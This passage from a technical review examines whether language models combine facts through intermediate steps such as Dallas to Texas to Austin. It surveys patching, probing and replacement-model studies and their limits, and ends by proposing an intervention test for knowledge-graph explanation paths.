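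If the probability of "Austin" falls from 0.96 to 0.20, the effect is 0.76. If "Sacramento" rises to 0.70 at the same time, the copied numbers must have contained information specific to the Oakland question.

It is less clear what information the copied activations carried. Patching the city's name in the first layer amounts to changing the question, and patching the last word in the last layer may only copy the finished answer. To test for a copied answer, the experimenter could save the activations from a different question, such as "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is". If the patched Dallas run gives "Sacramento" rather than "Los Angeles", the copied activations did not contain a finished answer, but they could still represent either California or Oakland. The feature replacement by Lindsey and colleagues is more precise because it changed the state and left the "Dallas"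 features alone.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction. They spoil a question, restore one part of the model's state from a good run, and check whether the right answer returns, as *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. This tests whether that part is enough to produce the answer, while putting spoiled activations into a good run tests whether the part is necessary. If two parts carry the same information, neither may be necessary on its own, just as with duplicate facts in a prompt.

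### Early studies of two-step recall

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for hidden intermediate steps in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In this example, the intermediate step is identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother's name, Lula.

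The test of the first step compared this prompt with one about another song, "Thriller". In about 70% of such comparisons, the prompt that pointed to the right singer made his name more prominent in the model's later layers. The test of the second step increased the name's prominence inside the model. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% for each test.

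Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, against 25% by chance. But the tests succeeded separately on 70% and 60% of prompts, so if the results were unrelated, both would succeed on 42%. The overall figure is therefore not evidence that the steps work together. The results by kind of question are more convincing, since both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time for up to 23% of the 52 kinds. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

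In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They tried to exclude shortcuts by removing any question that a model could answer without the song's title, or without the words "the performer of". For the remaining questions, they looked for John Lennon in the activations at the word "Imagine" and for Yoko Ono in those at the end of the prompt. Lennon usually appeared in earlier layers than Ono, which fits a process that identifies the performer first and then the spouse.

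### Why reading an entity is not enough

Finding an entity in a model's activations is called probing. A common kind of probe is a small network that learns to predict whether the activations represent, say, John Lennon. Biran and colleagues instead used Patchscopes. They copied the activations into an unrelated prompt that asks for a short description, and checked whether the model described Lennon. Although this involves patching, it only reads the activations and doesn't test what they do in the original question.

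The same study compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions where it knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, was readable in 46% of both the correct and the incorrect cases. In Pythia 6.9B, it was readable in 75% of the correct cases and 78% of the incorrect ones. Because the models often had the intermediate entity available and still gave the wrong answer, reading "Texas" in a model's activations is weak evidence that Texas led to "Austin".

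A probe may also add information of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs that methods that describe activations in words draw on the describing model's own knowledge. For example, if the activations contained only "the performer of Imagine", the describing model might infer that this is Lennon.

Intervening, by changing the entity and checking the answer, gives stronger evidence. Biran and colleagues tried an intervention called back-patching, in which they copied activations from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word and let the model continue. This gave the model more layers to finish, and it corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word. They conclude that models sometimes find the intermediate entity too late to look up the next fact.

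That may be right, but back-patching counted as a success if any combination of layers gave the correct answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations, so some successes could be due to chance. Back-patching also shows only that the model could have reached the answer this way, not that it did so on the questions it answered correctly.

### Newer models and longer chains

Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing anything down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model had to answer immediately. These are the percentages of correct answers:

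| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models scored at or near chance on questions that required four facts. Greenblatt chose the questions so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, and paired facts that seldom appear together, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the combinations. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60%, perhaps because it gave the model room for more computation. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly, so any response that contained some was counted as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini sometimes wrote out reasoning that did not appear in the response.

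The scores show that these models can combine facts internally, but they don't show which steps the models take. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models trained on invented facts failed to combine two of them but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So a model may have learned both triples in a path and still be unable to use them together.

With longer chains, it is doubtful even that the steps happen in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four steps. They used Patchscopes to look for the first intermediate entity at the subject of the question and the final answer at the last word. On two-step questions in Llama 3, the intermediate entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer became readable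 first, at layer 4.2 on average, and the intermediate entity at layer 5.6.

This is hard to reconcile with a model that follows the path one triple at a time. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. If so, an explanation could list the right facts in an order unrelated to the model's computation. However, most of this evidence comes from reading activations, and Patchscopes gives noisy results in early layers. Liu and colleagues filtered out some of the noise and used patching, which indicated that early recall of the answer can influence the model's choice.

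### What a replacement model can miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, they think they have found only a small part of the mechanism. The Dallas example is one of the successes, so it cannot show how often models use intermediate steps.

One way to measure what is missing is to keep only the selected parts of a model, set everything else to its average value, and see how much of the original behaviour survives:

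share preserved = (selected parts − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is a score for the behaviour, such as the gap between a right and a wrong word. If the gap is 5 in the whole model and 0 with everything averaged out, a set of parts that gives a gap of 1.05 preserves 0.21 of the behaviour. Researchers in this field also use the word faithfulness for this fraction. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), 0.21 was the actual score for the sets of features that one well-known study interpreted. Removing some of the error terms, which people could not interpret, also severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features depended on them.

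Newer replacement models can match the original model's output very closely. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. But *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes matching a model's outputs from matching its internal steps, and only matching the internal steps would support an explanation such as the chain Dallas, Texas, Austin.

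The method used for Claude can reproduce a model's output while misrepresenting how the model computed it. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Its training contributes to this by rewarding explanations with few active features. If the same thing happened with Claude, the attribution graph would exaggerate the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and understate the route through Texas.

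Replacing Texas with California gives more reliable evidence because it was done in the original model. In such tests, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the final answer, because their procedure guarantees some of the internal changes that the graph predicts.

However, the test does not measure how much each route contributed to the normal answer. If the shortcut alone would have produced "Austin", the route through Texas was one of two sufficient causes, and an explanation that gives only that route is incomplete.

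### Comparing graph paths with internal evidence

No published study seems to have tested the path that a knowledge-graph explanation gives for an answer by changing the corresponding step inside the model. In the closest study, *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025), Li, Han and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B questions about films, with 20 triples each, and compared the model's internal state with the shortest path from the question to the correct answer.

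One measure is the model's attention to the path while it answers, minus its attention to everything else. The other is how similar its activations for the answer are to those for the path and related triples. Across 5,000 answers, wrong ones had slightly more attention on the path and noticeably less similarity to the triples than correct ones.

These differences are too small to identify the path as the cause of an answer. Attention to the path scored 0.55 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and both measures together scored 0.66. The published detector reaches 0.83 only by also using surface features such as answer length and the number of commas. Li and colleagues hoped to establish causal relationships, but they didn't change any triples or activations. A model that produced an answer from memory, without using the matching triple, could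 also have activations that resemble that triple. The questions also need only one fact, so there is no intermediate entity to look for.

Other work covers parts of the comparison. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that attribution graphs for correct answers tend to be deeper and better connected than those for unfaithful ones, but it uses the shape of the graph, not a path of facts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares internal features with a model's written reasoning, and notes that tracing long reasoning in full takes a lot of computation. *Unveiling LLMs* (2024) turns a model's activations into a knowledge graph, layer by layer, but reading triples from activations doesn't show whether the model used them.

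*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) applies circuit tracing to models that find paths through a graph. The models are small and were trained from scratch for this task, and the paper acknowledges a gap between them and real language models.

The missing test would be fairly simple for a question with a clear intermediate entity. Suppose a model is asked where the winners of the 1946 World Series play, it answers "Busch Stadium", and the explanation is a path through the St. Louis Cardinals. An experimenter could replace the model's features for the Cardinals with those for the Boston Red Sox. If the answer changes to "Fenway Park", the team was a step in the computation. If it stays the same, the experimenter should try the replacement on a direct question about where the Cardinals play. If the replacement changes that answer but not the original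 one, the model probably didn't use the team to find the stadium.
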